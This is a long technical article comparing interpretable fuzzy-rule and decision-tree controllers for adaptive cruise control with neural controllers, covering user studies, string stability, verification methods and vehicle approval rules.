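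The article prints all 34 fuzzy rules, so readers can check them for gaps. All 25 rules for following another car require the speed error to be negative. Only two rules mention a speed error of zero, and both also require the two cars to be travelling at the same speed. If the three sets for speed error meet at zero in the usual way, no rule in the basic controller applies when the car is at exactly its set speed and closing fast on a car just ahead. If the set speed in the emergency test was 50 km/h, this gap could be why the basic controller failed, though Shaout and colleagues attribute the failure to its lack of emergency rules.

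The emergency rules fill that gap only while the lead car is slowing down. A stationary car has zero acceleration, so none of the four would apply. In a real car, a slight change in speed would probably make the car-following rules apply again, but an engineer should not depend on that. None of the three test scenarios has the controlled car approach a stationary vehicle at its set speed, so the tests missed a possible danger that an engineer can find by reading the rules.

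### Trees that learn to drive

A learned controller can be readable without being fuzzy. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the gap is below 12 metres, and the results lead to one of several endpoints, called leaves. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced trees in which each leaf contains a small linear formula for the command. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended this work and added a user study.

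The trees learn from reward, which is difficult because training needs to know how a small change in each number would affect the result. A small change in a tree usually has no effect, since the same question still gets the same answer. The method gets around this in four steps:

1. Each question starts with a weight for every input. The software keeps only the input with the largest weight and compares it with a threshold.
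2. It follows one branch, according to the answer, until it reaches a leaf.
3. It computes the command from the leaf's formula, which may use only a fixed number of inputs, such as one or two.
4. When it adjusts the weights, it calculates the changes as if the choices in the earlier steps had been gradual. Inputs that lost out can therefore gain weight and replace the winner later.

People therefore read the same tree that drove during training. An older method trained a gradual tree, which blends all its leaves much as a fuzzy controller blends its rules, and made the choices sharp only at the end. The resulting readable tree behaved very differently from the gradual one. In a lane-keeping task, the gradual tree drove well, with an average score of 465, but the readable tree scored about −43,500.

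Paleja and colleagues tested their trees on six simulated tasks. Two were standard control problems, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The other four were driving tasks. In one, the controller had to keep a car in a curving lane, and in the other three it had to smooth traffic flow on different kinds of closed track. The table compares trees whose formulas use two inputs against the best of three neural networks of different sizes. Higher scores are better.

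| Driving task | Tree's score | Numbers in tree | Best network's score | Numbers in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curving lane | 458.5 | 125 | 478.2 | 69,377 |
| Ring with one lane | 121.9 | 125 | 121.8 | 151 |
| Ring with several lanes | 1,280.4 | 205 | 1,239.5 | 3,266 |
| Figure of eight | 1,088.6 | 125 | 1,104.3 | 73,473 |

The largest gain reported in the abstract, 33%, comes from the ring with several lanes and compares the tree with the average of the three networks, one of which did very badly. Compared with the best network, the gain is about 3%, so it is fairer to say that the tree does about as well with far fewer numbers. In the figure of eight, an ordinary decision tree with only 46 numbers, trained to imitate the largest network, had the highest average score.

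A more realistic test used a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, where the car had to join from one ramp and leave by another. Over ten runs, a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. The largest network, with 71,426 parameters, had one collision, two cases of hard braking and three unsafe lane changes, but a network with 862 parameters had none of these. Other trees did much worse. One that also had four leaves, but used only one input in each formula and was easier to read than the first, attempted 30 unsafe lane changes.

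A single decision is easier to trace in a tree than in fuzzy rules, because only one leaf produces the command. But the command can jump when an input crosses a threshold, as it did in the nine-rule controller with sharp borders.

### What clean inputs leave out

In all of these comparisons, the controller receives a short list of named quantities. The ACC controllers get three or four, and the I-94 trees get 19, including the distance and speed of the nearest cars in each lane. In the simulations, these numbers are exact. The buggy had real sensors, which caused problems even with only two inputs. The lidar sometimes failed to detect a brightly lit surface, and the speed sensor, which pointed at the ground, was affected by the light and the texture of the road.

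A camera supplies millions of pixel values instead. Trees and fuzzy rules are readable only when their inputs are meaningful, so in a car that relies on cameras, a readable controller needs a perception network to produce quantities like the gap. These studies make it plausible that such a controller could match a neural one at distance keeping or simple lane changes if perception works. They do not test whether a readable controller could replace a network that plans directly from images. Such a network can use details that nobody has defined as inputs, such as a pedestrian glancing over their shoulder.

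### Is there a price for readability?

Many researchers assume that making a model understandable means giving up some accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and advised researchers to seek accuracy first and then try to understand the result. On this view, engineers should use the network that drives best and improve the methods for explaining it.

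In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She argues that when the inputs are well-structured and meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and a readable model can end up more accurate because people notice and correct its faults. She also objects to explaining opaque models afterwards, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases.

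The driving results mostly support Rudin, but they come from tasks with the kind of inputs for which her claim is strongest. The trees also show that making a readable controller simpler can lower its score. In the spacecraft task, where 200 counts as a successful landing, trees with eight leaves scored 190 with one input per formula, 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight. In the ring with several lanes, however, using every input lowered the score from 1,280 to 1,249. Whether a more readable controller performs worse depends on the task, and an engineer has to measure it.

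Average scores may also miss the most important difference in performance. Two controllers with equal scores could differ in how they handle an event that occurs once in a million kilometres, and ten simulated runs will not reveal this. Those who share Breiman's view could argue that only a large network will have learned to handle rare events, while those who share Rudin's could answer that only a readable controller lets people find out beforehand whether it will handle them. None of these experiments was large enough to settle the disagreement.

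### Testing people on fuzzy rules

Most studies of people and fuzzy systems collect opinions. *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* reports a web poll in which answers varied, but a closer comparison revealed some distinct user profiles. It concluded that a useful index must adapt to the user's criteria and the problem. The practitioners who compared flat and split rule bases disagreed in a similar way.

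*Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (2025) presents FuzzIC, a software tool that computes various interpretability criteria for a rule base, and a study of whether those criteria matter to users. Some of the criteria significantly improved interpretability in practice, while others had less influence than expected. Designers who optimise every criterion on the usual lists may therefore be working on some that help readers little.

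The form of the explanation can matter as well as the rules. *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language* reports a web survey about a fuzzy system that classified leaves. People found its decisions easier to understand when they received a description in words of how the system reached them. This suggests that fuzzy rules can need further explanation even though they are already in words.

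### Tree against network

The user study by Paleja and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing a readable driving controller with a neural one. In an online survey, 34 people saw a decision tree, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. For each controller, they had to calculate two commands from each of three sets of inputs, for a total of six answers.

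Participants calculated the tree diagram's commands more accurately than the network's. They were much faster with both the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. Results for the tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic situation improved participants' results.

The study measured whether people can do a controller's arithmetic by hand. Following a few branches and adding up a short formula is obviously easier than multiplying through the layers of a network, but an engineer would use a computer for either. The participants did not have to predict where the car would be five seconds later, find a mistake in the controller or decide whether it was safe.

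### When a clear model hides its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that these abilities do not always occur together. Their experiments had 3,800 participants, who used a model's predictions to help make their own. The models behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see how they worked. None of the experiments involved driving.

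People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. When the model made a large mistake, those who could see inside the model were worse at noticing and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

This finding is a serious concern for anyone who wants to show active rules on a dashboard. A safety driver has a second or two to notice that the car is not braking, and a list of four rules with their strengths could distract from the road. The finding applies less directly to an engineer checking a rule table at a desk, who has time and is looking for errors in the rules, whereas the participants had to notice that a working model had given a bad answer in a particular case. Even so, people who can predict a controller's output may still miss its mistakes.

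### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies had people inspect a fuzzy and a neural driving controller side by side. The CW-Net experiments tested explanations of a neural planner but did not include a fuzzy controller. An experiment comparing the two would be fairly cheap because it needs no real car.

The researchers could start with a distance controller like the nine-rule example and train a small neural network to give almost the same commands. If both drive equally well, a difference in people's answers cannot come from a difference in driving. A third group could receive a fuzzy controller with learned sets, to test whether any advantage in understanding remains after training. All participants should have the control surface and be able to enter values and see the output, since engineers have these tools for any controller. Without them, participants would do worse with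 the neural network simply because they cannot do several thousand multiplications by hand.

Participants should be people who might approve such a controller, and they should do more than rate its clarity. They could predict the command in a new situation, predict whether the gap will grow or shrink over the next five seconds, and search for a planted fault. One fault might be a wrong sign, which is easy to see in the table. Another might be maximum braking of 2 m/s² instead of 3, which leaves the table looking orderly. A third might be in the fuzzy sets, with every rule still correct. Some controllers should have no fault, so that researchers can count false alarms.

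About 40 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference if half of those with the neural network found a given fault and 80% of those with the fuzzy rules did. A large advantage for the rules would be the first direct evidence for the advocates' claim. If the groups did equally well, people were probably finding the fault mainly by looking at the control surface, which an engineer could plot for any controller with two inputs. The researchers should then repeat the test with six inputs, because nobody could see the whole surface at once and the rule base would have hundreds of rules.

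## Which dangers does reading the rules not reveal?

An engineer who found every planted fault in such an experiment could still approve a dangerous car. The sensors may supply wrong numbers, the designer may have left out an important input, or individually reasonable commands may together produce bad driving over the next minute. These problems are not a reason to prefer a neural controller, which can have all three, but they do limit the benefit of readable rules.

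### Wrong numbers from the sensors

Suppose the car with the nine-rule controller is 5 metres too close and closing at 2 m/s, but the radar overestimates the gap by 10 metres. The controller receives *e* = 5 instead of −5 and brakes at 0.3 m/s² instead of 0.975, even though every rule is correct. The rules help an engineer work out how much harm an error of a given size would do, since each metre of error changes the command by at most 0.075 m/s² in this situation. But they don't show how often the radar is wrong by 10 metres or whether it is worse in heavy rain, so someone has to test the radar to find out.

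A different kind of failure occurs when the radar loses the car ahead altogether. Kim, Dickerson and Kosko (1996), in *Fuzzy throttle and brake control for platoons of smart cars*, describe road tests in which a Lincoln Town Car followed another car along Interstate 15 in California under fuzzy control. On one uphill stretch the radar briefly lost the lead car, and the follower held its throttle constant until the radar detected a new target. This was reasonable for a moment on a climb, with a desired gap of 38 metres, but it would be a bad response if the lead car had just started to brake. A reader could not have predicted the response from the controller's rules, because none of them covers a lost target.

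Some designers build sensor uncertainty into the fuzzy sets. In an interval type-2 fuzzy set, a value's degree of membership is a range instead of a single number. Widyaningrum, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Adaptive Cruise Control under Sensor Uncertainty using Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Logic*, used such sets in an ACC system for a small model vehicle. Their set for "close" consists of two triangles, from 18 to 62 cm and from 22 to 58 cm. If both peak at 40 cm, a reading of 30 cm is "close" to a degree between 0.44 and 0.55. The software carries both limits through the rules and averages the two results at the end.

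This can smooth out small random errors, but the edges of the two triangles are only 4 cm apart, which allows an error of about 2 cm either way. The study reports an 89% success rate for the distance readings. If that means an average error of 11%, the readings would be off by more than 5 cm at the chosen safe distance of 50 cm. Widyaningrum and colleagues acknowledge that bumps in the track and electromagnetic interference can still cause unexpected outputs.

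Their test was also limited. The vehicle drove five times along a straight 6-metre track behind a moving object, and these runs were compared only with five under manual control. It averaged 34 seconds, compared with 44.6 under manual control, and its motor commands changed a little more gently. Neither result shows that it kept a safe distance. A reader of the rules would find "high deceleration" among the conclusions, but this only reduces the signal to the motor. The team left a braking mechanism to later work.

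### Inputs the designer left out

Kim and colleagues had already encountered the problem of slowing down without brakes. Their throttle controller had 147 rules and three inputs: the gap error, the relative speed and the difference in acceleration between the two cars. It had no input for road slope and could not use the brakes. On the motorway, the following car got close to the lead car when going downhill. In a simulation with a detailed car model from Ford, the following car was supposed to stay 9 metres behind the lead car but ran into it on a 5% downhill grade.

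The follower also hit the lead car in another simulation, when the lead car slowed gently from 70 to 50 mph over ten seconds, or about 0.09 g. Closing the throttle did not slow the follower enough. Kim and colleagues then added a brake controller with 25 rules. On the same downhill grade, the follower came within 5 metres of the leader but did not hit it.

Checking the 147 rules for errors would not have revealed the cause of these collisions. Reducing the throttle when the gap is short and shrinking is correct on any road. An inspector would have had to ask whether reducing the throttle is always enough, which depends on the car and the hill.

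The nine-rule controller can brake, but it could still follow too closely on a downhill slope. Suppose the software below it converts each commanded acceleration into engine torque or brake pressure as if the road were level. On a 5% downhill grade, gravity adds about 0.49 m/s², so the car holds a steady speed only while the controller commands 0.49 m/s² of braking. When both cars travel at the same speed, the controller commands that much braking only if the gap error is −0.49/0.075, or about −6.5 metres. The car would therefore follow 6.5 metres too close all the way down the hill, and an engineer who compared each command with the table would find nothing wrong. This might be tolerable with a desired gap of 37 metres, but with a desired gap of 9 metres it would leave only 2.5 metres.

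Missing inputs are hard to notice because a rule base contains only the quantities that its designer thought of. To find them, an engineer needs to compare the list of inputs with a separate list of hazards, such as slopes, ice, trailers and worn brakes. Readable controllers have an advantage here because their inputs have names. The missing link between weather and bends in Simic's cruise control is visible in a diagram, whereas it took a separate investigation to find that the planner in the CW-Net tests had no suitable input for cyclists.

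### A queue of cars with sensible rules

A sequence of commands can also be wrong even when each command is right on its own. In a line of cars, for example, every car might use the linear law from the braking side of the nine-rule controller, *a* = 0.075*e* + 0.3*r*, with a fixed desired gap, while the first car's speed gently rises and falls.

Let *u* be the speed of the car ahead and *v* the follower's own speed. The relative speed *r* is *u* − *v*, and the gap error *e* changes at the rate *r*. Differentiating the law once therefore gives

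*v*″ = 0.075(*u* − *v*) + 0.3(*u*′ − *v*′).

Engineers usually solve such equations with the Laplace transform, which replaces each differentiation with multiplication by a variable *s*. Collecting the terms in *u* and *v* gives the ratio of the follower's speed disturbance to that of the car ahead:

*G*(*s*) = (0.3*s* + 0.075) / (*s*² + 0.3*s* + 0.075).

For a regular swing of *ω* radians per second, one puts *s* = i*ω*, where i is the square root of −1. The size of the resulting complex number is the factor by which the swing grows or shrinks from one car to the next:

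|*G*|² = (0.075² + 0.3²*ω*²) / ((0.075 − *ω*²)² + 0.3²*ω*²).

At *ω* = 0.27, which is one swing every 23 seconds, |*G*| is about 1.36. If the first car's speed varies by 1 m/s either way, the cars behind it do this:

| Follower | Speed varies either way by (m/s) | Gap varies either way by (m) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Third | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Fifth | 4.7 | 11.5 |

A driving instructor might endorse every rule. A passenger in the first following car would notice little, and that car would settle at the right gap if the lead car held its speed, but the danger becomes obvious only several cars back.

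The calculation is a linear approximation that uses the braking formula throughout, although the controller responds more weakly when the gap is too long or the lead car is pulling away. With the weakest coefficients, 0.05 and 0.2, the worst swing grows by 55% per car, compared with 41% for the braking coefficients, so the weaker response is unlikely to stop the swings from growing. The calculation also omits sensor and brake delays. From the seventh follower on, the closing speed would exceed 5 m/s, and the real controller would then brake less than the formula requires.

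Changing the two coefficients cannot solve the problem while the desired gap stays constant. If *k₁* is the coefficient for the gap and *k₂* the one for the relative speed, the denominator of |*G*|² minus its numerator is *ω*⁴ − 2*k₁ω*². The swing therefore grows whenever *ω*² is less than 2*k₁*, whatever the value of *k₂*. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in their review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, note that studies in the mid-1990s had ruled out constant spacing because it lacks basic stability properties.

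The usual remedy is a desired gap that grows with the car's own speed, for example a few metres plus the distance the car covers in *h* seconds. When the follower speeds up, its desired gap then grows too, which holds it back and damps the swings. For this law, the general condition in the review becomes

*k₁h*² + 2*k₂h* ≥ 2.

With the original coefficients, *h* must be at least about 2.5 seconds. According to the review, ISO 15622 recommends time gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, so this controller would need different rules as well as a different gap. At 1.5 seconds, the worst swing would still grow by about 8% per car. To prevent that, *k₂* would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.61. This would roughly double the braking in the Right and Closing cell, from 1.5 to 3 m/s², and nobody could tell from the table alone that the stronger braking was needed.

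Production cars have this problem too. Korbmacher and colleagues summarise *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), which tested seven cars with ACC over more than 1,200 miles. All seven amplified disturbances at every setting. In a line of eight vehicles, a 6 mph disturbance grew to 19 mph, and the last car slowed below its ACC's minimum operating speed.

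Some disturbances shrink as they pass down a line of cars. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, fitted a model to a production electric car and found that even moderately long lines of such cars damped some disturbances. In the calculation above, any swing that takes less than about 16 seconds shrinks from car to car.

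A queue's behaviour can also depend on settings outside the car-following rules. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, model ACC with a law of the same form and a gap that grows with speed. In simulations, they changed only the distance at which the car switches between holding its set speed and following the car ahead. A better choice of distance reduced the average variation in speed by up to 39.7%.

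The queue problem may also occur in fuzzy control. In a three-car simulation by Kim and colleagues with a fixed gap of 9 metres, the third car kept its distance less steadily than the second. This fits the derivation, but a single simulated drive over hills is weak evidence.

### Jumping between throttle and brake

Some faults that develop over time do so much faster. In *Adaptive Cruise Control of A Simscape Driveline Vehicle Model Using Fuzzy Logic*, Mahmood, Almaged and colleagues (2023) simulated a fuzzy ACC system with 49 rules. When the gap suddenly shrank, the car stopped from 30 mph in 6 seconds. But the throttle and brake fluctuated rapidly, especially when the gap dropped below the safe distance, and according to the study, passengers might find this uncomfortable.

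The rule table does not reveal this, because its outputs are in the right order along every row and column. One likely cause is that an input is the change in the error since the last step, so a sudden drop in the gap makes it very large for one step and small again at the next. Another is a switch outside the rule base that chooses whether the rules receive the speed error or the distance error, since changing from one to the other can cause a further jump. Kim and colleagues reduced a similar risk by adding a neutral region between throttle and brake, in which the throttle is off and the brake signal does not change.

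The switch also makes the words in the rules ambiguous. The speed error is the desired speed minus the actual speed, so a positive value means the car should accelerate. The distance error is the safe distance minus the actual distance, so a positive value means the car is too close and should brake. Mahmood and colleagues multiply the distance error by a factor to bring it into the same range as the speed error. The same 49 rules can work for both errors only if this factor also reverses the sign, and a reader cannot check that in the rule table.

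### Proving stability without using the words

An engineer can look for faults like these in simulations, but each run covers only one starting situation. A mathematical proof can cover all starting situations at once, even if nobody understands the controller's rules.

In a Takagi-Sugeno system, the rules conclude with formulas. The standard proof that such a system is stable uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero in the desired state, positive in every other state, and falls until the system reaches that state, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If such a function exists, the car must settle at the right gap. Kazuo Tanaka and Michio Sugeno developed this approach for fuzzy control in the early 1990s.

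Take an invented controller with two rules:

- IF the gap is Short THEN accelerate at 0.075*e* + 0.3*r*.
- IF the gap is Long THEN accelerate at 0.05*e* + 0.2*r*.

If the lead car holds its speed and the desired gap is fixed, *e* changes at the rate *r*, and *r* changes at the rate −*a*. A suitable Lyapunov function is

*V* = 0.08*e*² + 0.2*er* + *r*².

If only the first rule is active, *V* changes at the rate −0.015*e*² − 0.05*er* − 0.4*r*². If only the second is active, the rate is −0.01*e*² + 0.02*er* − 0.2*r*². Both expressions are negative unless *e* and *r* are both zero. When both rules are active, the rate is an average of the two, weighted by the rule strengths, so it is also negative. At *e* = −5 and *r* = −2, for example, *V* is 8 and falls at a rate between 0.85 and 2.475 per second, depending on the rule strengths.

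This proof does not use the fuzzy sets, so it can hold for a controller with meaningless labels as well as for a readable one. If someone swapped "Short" and "Long", or a learning algorithm distorted the sets until neither word meant anything, the car would still settle as long as at least one rule was always active.

With more rules or more quantities, engineers use software to find the function. They write it as *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* is a list of the quantities that describe the situation, here *e* and *r*, and *P* is a symmetric grid of numbers. Another grid, *Aᵢ*, describes how *x* changes when only rule *i* is active. The software looks for a single *P* that satisfies

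*P* > 0 and *Aᵢ*ᵀ*P* + *PAᵢ* < 0 for every rule *i*.

Here "> 0" and "< 0" mean that multiplying the grid by *x* on both sides gives a positive or negative number, respectively, for every *x* other than zero. These conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve efficiently. If the vehicle needs several linear models, such as for different speeds, the same *P* must work for every combination of model and rule that can occur together. The car may always settle even if no single function of this form fits all the rules, so failing to find a *P* does not prove that the car is unstable.

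The proof for the two-rule controller also gives a limit on how close the car can get. Starting from *V* = 8, the gap can never be more than about 10.7 metres shorter than desired. That rules out a collision if the desired gap is 37 metres, but not if it is 9 metres. The proof assumes that the car delivers each commanded acceleration at once, that the sensors report the gap and relative speed exactly and without delay, and that the lead car holds its speed. Because of the last assumption, the proof does not cover the queue. The first rule uses the same formula that makes swings grow from car to car.

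Engineers can apply Lyapunov's idea to a whole line of cars. Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2025) developed tools for this in *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* and used them to design cruise controllers. Their tools apply to lines of identical vehicles that each react to the vehicles in front and behind, whereas ordinary ACC reacts only to the car in front.

### Checking a neural controller from every starting point

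For neural controllers, engineers often use reachability analysis, which calculates limits on everything the car could do from a whole range of starting situations:

1. The engineer specifies the range, such as all gaps between 79 and 100 metres.
2. The software works out limits for the network's command. For example, if an input lies between 3 and 4 and its weight is −2, their product lies between −8 and −6. The software carries such limits through every layer.
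3. It uses the equations of motion to find a region that contains every situation the car could be in when the network issues its next command.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from that region until the chosen time is up.

If the region never includes a forbidden situation, the controller is safe for every start in the range, provided the equations are right. Because the limits have to be fairly wide, the region may grow to include dangers the car could never reach. The result is then "unknown", and the engineer can split the range into smaller parts and try again. The same analysis can work for a fuzzy controller.

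The ARCH verification competition, in which research groups apply their software to shared problems, includes an ACC benchmark. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 units. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. The car starts at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 metres behind a lead car travelling at about 32 m/s, which suddenly brakes at about 2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools in the competition proved that the controller meets this requirement, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

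A car could meet this requirement without reacting to the lead car at all. The benchmark's equations imply that a car holding a constant 30.2 m/s, even from the shortest starting gap, would still be about 67 metres behind after 5 seconds, when the required gap is about 52 metres. It would break the rule only after about 6.6 seconds. The benchmark is a useful test of verification software, but passing it is weak evidence that a controller follows other cars safely. Checking a controller without understanding it carries the risk that the proof succeeds only because the requirement is too weak.

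The proof also depends on the vehicle model. The benchmark includes a short lag in the cars' response to commands and a little air resistance, but no slopes, gear changes or slippery roads. The network receives the exact state of both cars. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which uses the benchmark with time divided into steps, likewise calculates the network's inputs from the cars' true positions and speeds, with no sensor in between.

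Even a small change in the model can reverse a result. One of the four tools, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of at intervals. On a single-pendulum benchmark, the controller failed under this assumption, although the other three tools had proved that it met the requirement when it updated its command at intervals.

Safety guarantees also depend on assumptions about the other driver. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents a method for finding and correcting unsafe behaviour. The method repaired all five trained versions of one type of ACC controller, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. But the lead car in that task travels at a constant speed, so the repair does not guarantee safety when a real driver brakes.

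Verification tools can also find faults that a person would probably miss by reading weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes an ACC benchmark on which the highest-scoring tool proved the required property in 34 cases and found violations in 16.

For now, reachability analysis works only for fairly small controllers. The networks in the ARCH competition have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. On a simulated drone benchmark, one tool needed 33 seconds, another took almost an hour, and a third produced no result. A network that plans from camera images is far larger, and engineers have no equations that describe every image a camera might produce.

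If engineers know the largest error a sensor can make, they can include it in either kind of proof, for example by letting the measured gap differ from the real one by up to 2 metres. This does not help when the radar loses the car ahead, because then there is no measurement. Engineers have to test the radar itself for such failures, whether the controller has nine rules or 4,417 weights.

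## Do vehicle safety rules ask for a readable controller?

In much of the world, a manufacturer needs a government authority's approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. As of October 2026, none of the main international or European rules for automated driving requires a controller that the authority's staff can read. Manufacturers must still explain their systems, and some of those explanations are much easier to write for a fuzzy controller with nine rules than for a neural network.

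### What a manufacturer has to explain in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

The manufacturer must provide a documentation package in which the system's functions and control strategies "shall be explained". The regulation defines a control strategy as a way of staying safe under particular conditions, such as lowering the top speed in bad weather. A manufacturer can explain such a strategy without explaining how the software computes a braking command, so this wording does not require a readable controller.

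Another requirement comes closer to interpretability. The manufacturer of an automated driving system (ADS) must list every input and its working range, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". For the nine-rule distance controller, the table of rules and the six points that define its sets would be a complete description. The regulation does not specify how detailed the description has to be for a neural planner that works from camera images. A manufacturer could presumably write that the planner uses the images to find lanes and obstacles, which is true but gives very little information about when the car will brake.

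The manufacturer must also show how it "determined the realisation of the ADS logic" during design and development. This requirement is about the process that produced the logic, so training and testing records could presumably satisfy it.

The authority then makes spot checks to establish that the argument for the system's safety is "understandable and logical". This requires people to understand the argument, which they can do even if nobody understands the network that controls the car. An example is "The car stops for stationary vehicles because it did so in all of these tests". The authority must separately judge whether the tests are sufficient.

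The manufacturer must keep a confidential hazard analysis that assessors can inspect, and the analysis must cover the decision-making process behind the car's driving. But the regulation does not require a design whose calculations a person can follow. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation to allow unlimited production of self-parking cars, but left these duties unchanged.

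### Tests, audits and recorded data

The authority must also test selected functions on a track, check the vehicle's overall behaviour in real traffic, and simulate faults in individual components. Manufacturers may use computer simulations to supplement the physical tests, but not to replace them. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, so manufacturers cannot prepare only for the cases that suit them.

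In one test, the vehicle must avoid a stationary car at speeds up to the system's maximum. In another, it follows a car that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. A fuzzy controller with a readable rule table would have to pass the same tests as a neural planner.

The manufacturer undergoes an audit of its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and correct dangers throughout the vehicle's life. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.

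Once on the road, the vehicle has to record events such as collisions, failures and the start of emergency braking. Each record includes the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for the event. These records don't have to include the active rules of a fuzzy controller or the internal values of a network. If emergency braking began late, an investigator might learn from the mandatory record when it began but not why it was late.

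### The UN rules

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and keeps its distance without the driver having to watch the road. Its annex on functional and operational safety requires an explanation of the system's functions and control strategies, in much the same terms as the later EU regulation. A readable design makes the paperwork easier under both regulations, but neither requires one.

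The newer UN rules cover automated driving systems in general. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two instruments because countries belong to different agreements.

The first is a UN Regulation for countries whose authorities approve vehicles. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The draft, provisionally No. 185, will be adopted and enter into force after that period unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027.

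The second is a global technical regulation, which countries have to put into their own law. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, says in its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a country may adopt all or part of the regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot.

Both instruments rely on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough. They compare the system with a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the World Forum that they depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's management system and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the minutes.

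Under such rules, interpretability matters only as far as it strengthens the manufacturer's safety argument. A manufacturer could submit the nine-rule table as direct evidence of what the controller commands in every situation. For a neural planner, it would need more evidence of other kinds, such as simulations and road tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence does not convince them.

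Neither the new UN rules nor the EU regulation applies to ordinary ACC, because the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Most of the fuzzy controllers described so far would therefore have to go through this process only if someone built them into an automated driving system.

### The exception in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the strongest wording on interpretability. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the organisations using them can "interpret a system's output". *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) examines this phrase along with other legal requirements. Interpreting an output requires less than following the calculation behind it. For example, the warning "stationary vehicle ahead, 85% certain" may be easy to interpret even if nobody knows how the 85% was calculated.

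Road vehicles are largely exempt from this duty. DEKRA (2025), a German inspection company, describes driver-assistance systems as high-risk under the Act, with exceptions for systems that authorities already assess through vehicle type approval. Article 13 and most of the Act's other duties do not apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval law. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. A later version of the regulation on fully automated vehicles could therefore require interpretability, but the Commission has a great deal of freedom in how it takes those requirements into account.

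### Voluntary standards

Manufacturers also use technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that fails to recognise a cyclist in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain.

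None of ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 requires a readable controller for conformity. A readable controller helps indirectly with ISO 21448, because manufacturers must find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and named inputs and rules make some of them easier to find. UL 4600 lets manufacturers choose the technology but requires them to justify their choice. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to treating opacity as a problem in itself. Documents on GlobalAutoRegs show that a UN group on AI in vehicles has catalogued 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, and matched them to measures in ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks.

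Voluntary standards can still influence approval. Assessors under the EU regulation must be competent in ISO 26262, which covers dangers from faults, and in ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448. They will therefore have learned to look for the dangers these standards describe when they judge a manufacturer's safety case.

### One hazard: a stopped car ahead

Late braking behind a stopped car shows what a readable controller can contribute to a safety case. Suppose a manufacturer submits the nine-rule distance controller as part of an automated driving system. The desired gap is fixed at 37 metres, the sensors are exact and the brakes respond at once.

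The table passes the coverage check because it has a rule for every combination of terms, but a trace shows that the car doesn't begin to brake until it is 57 metres from the stopped vehicle. At 67 metres, closing at 80 km/h, the gap error is +30 metres. Only the rule for Long and Closing is active, at full strength, and its output is 0.

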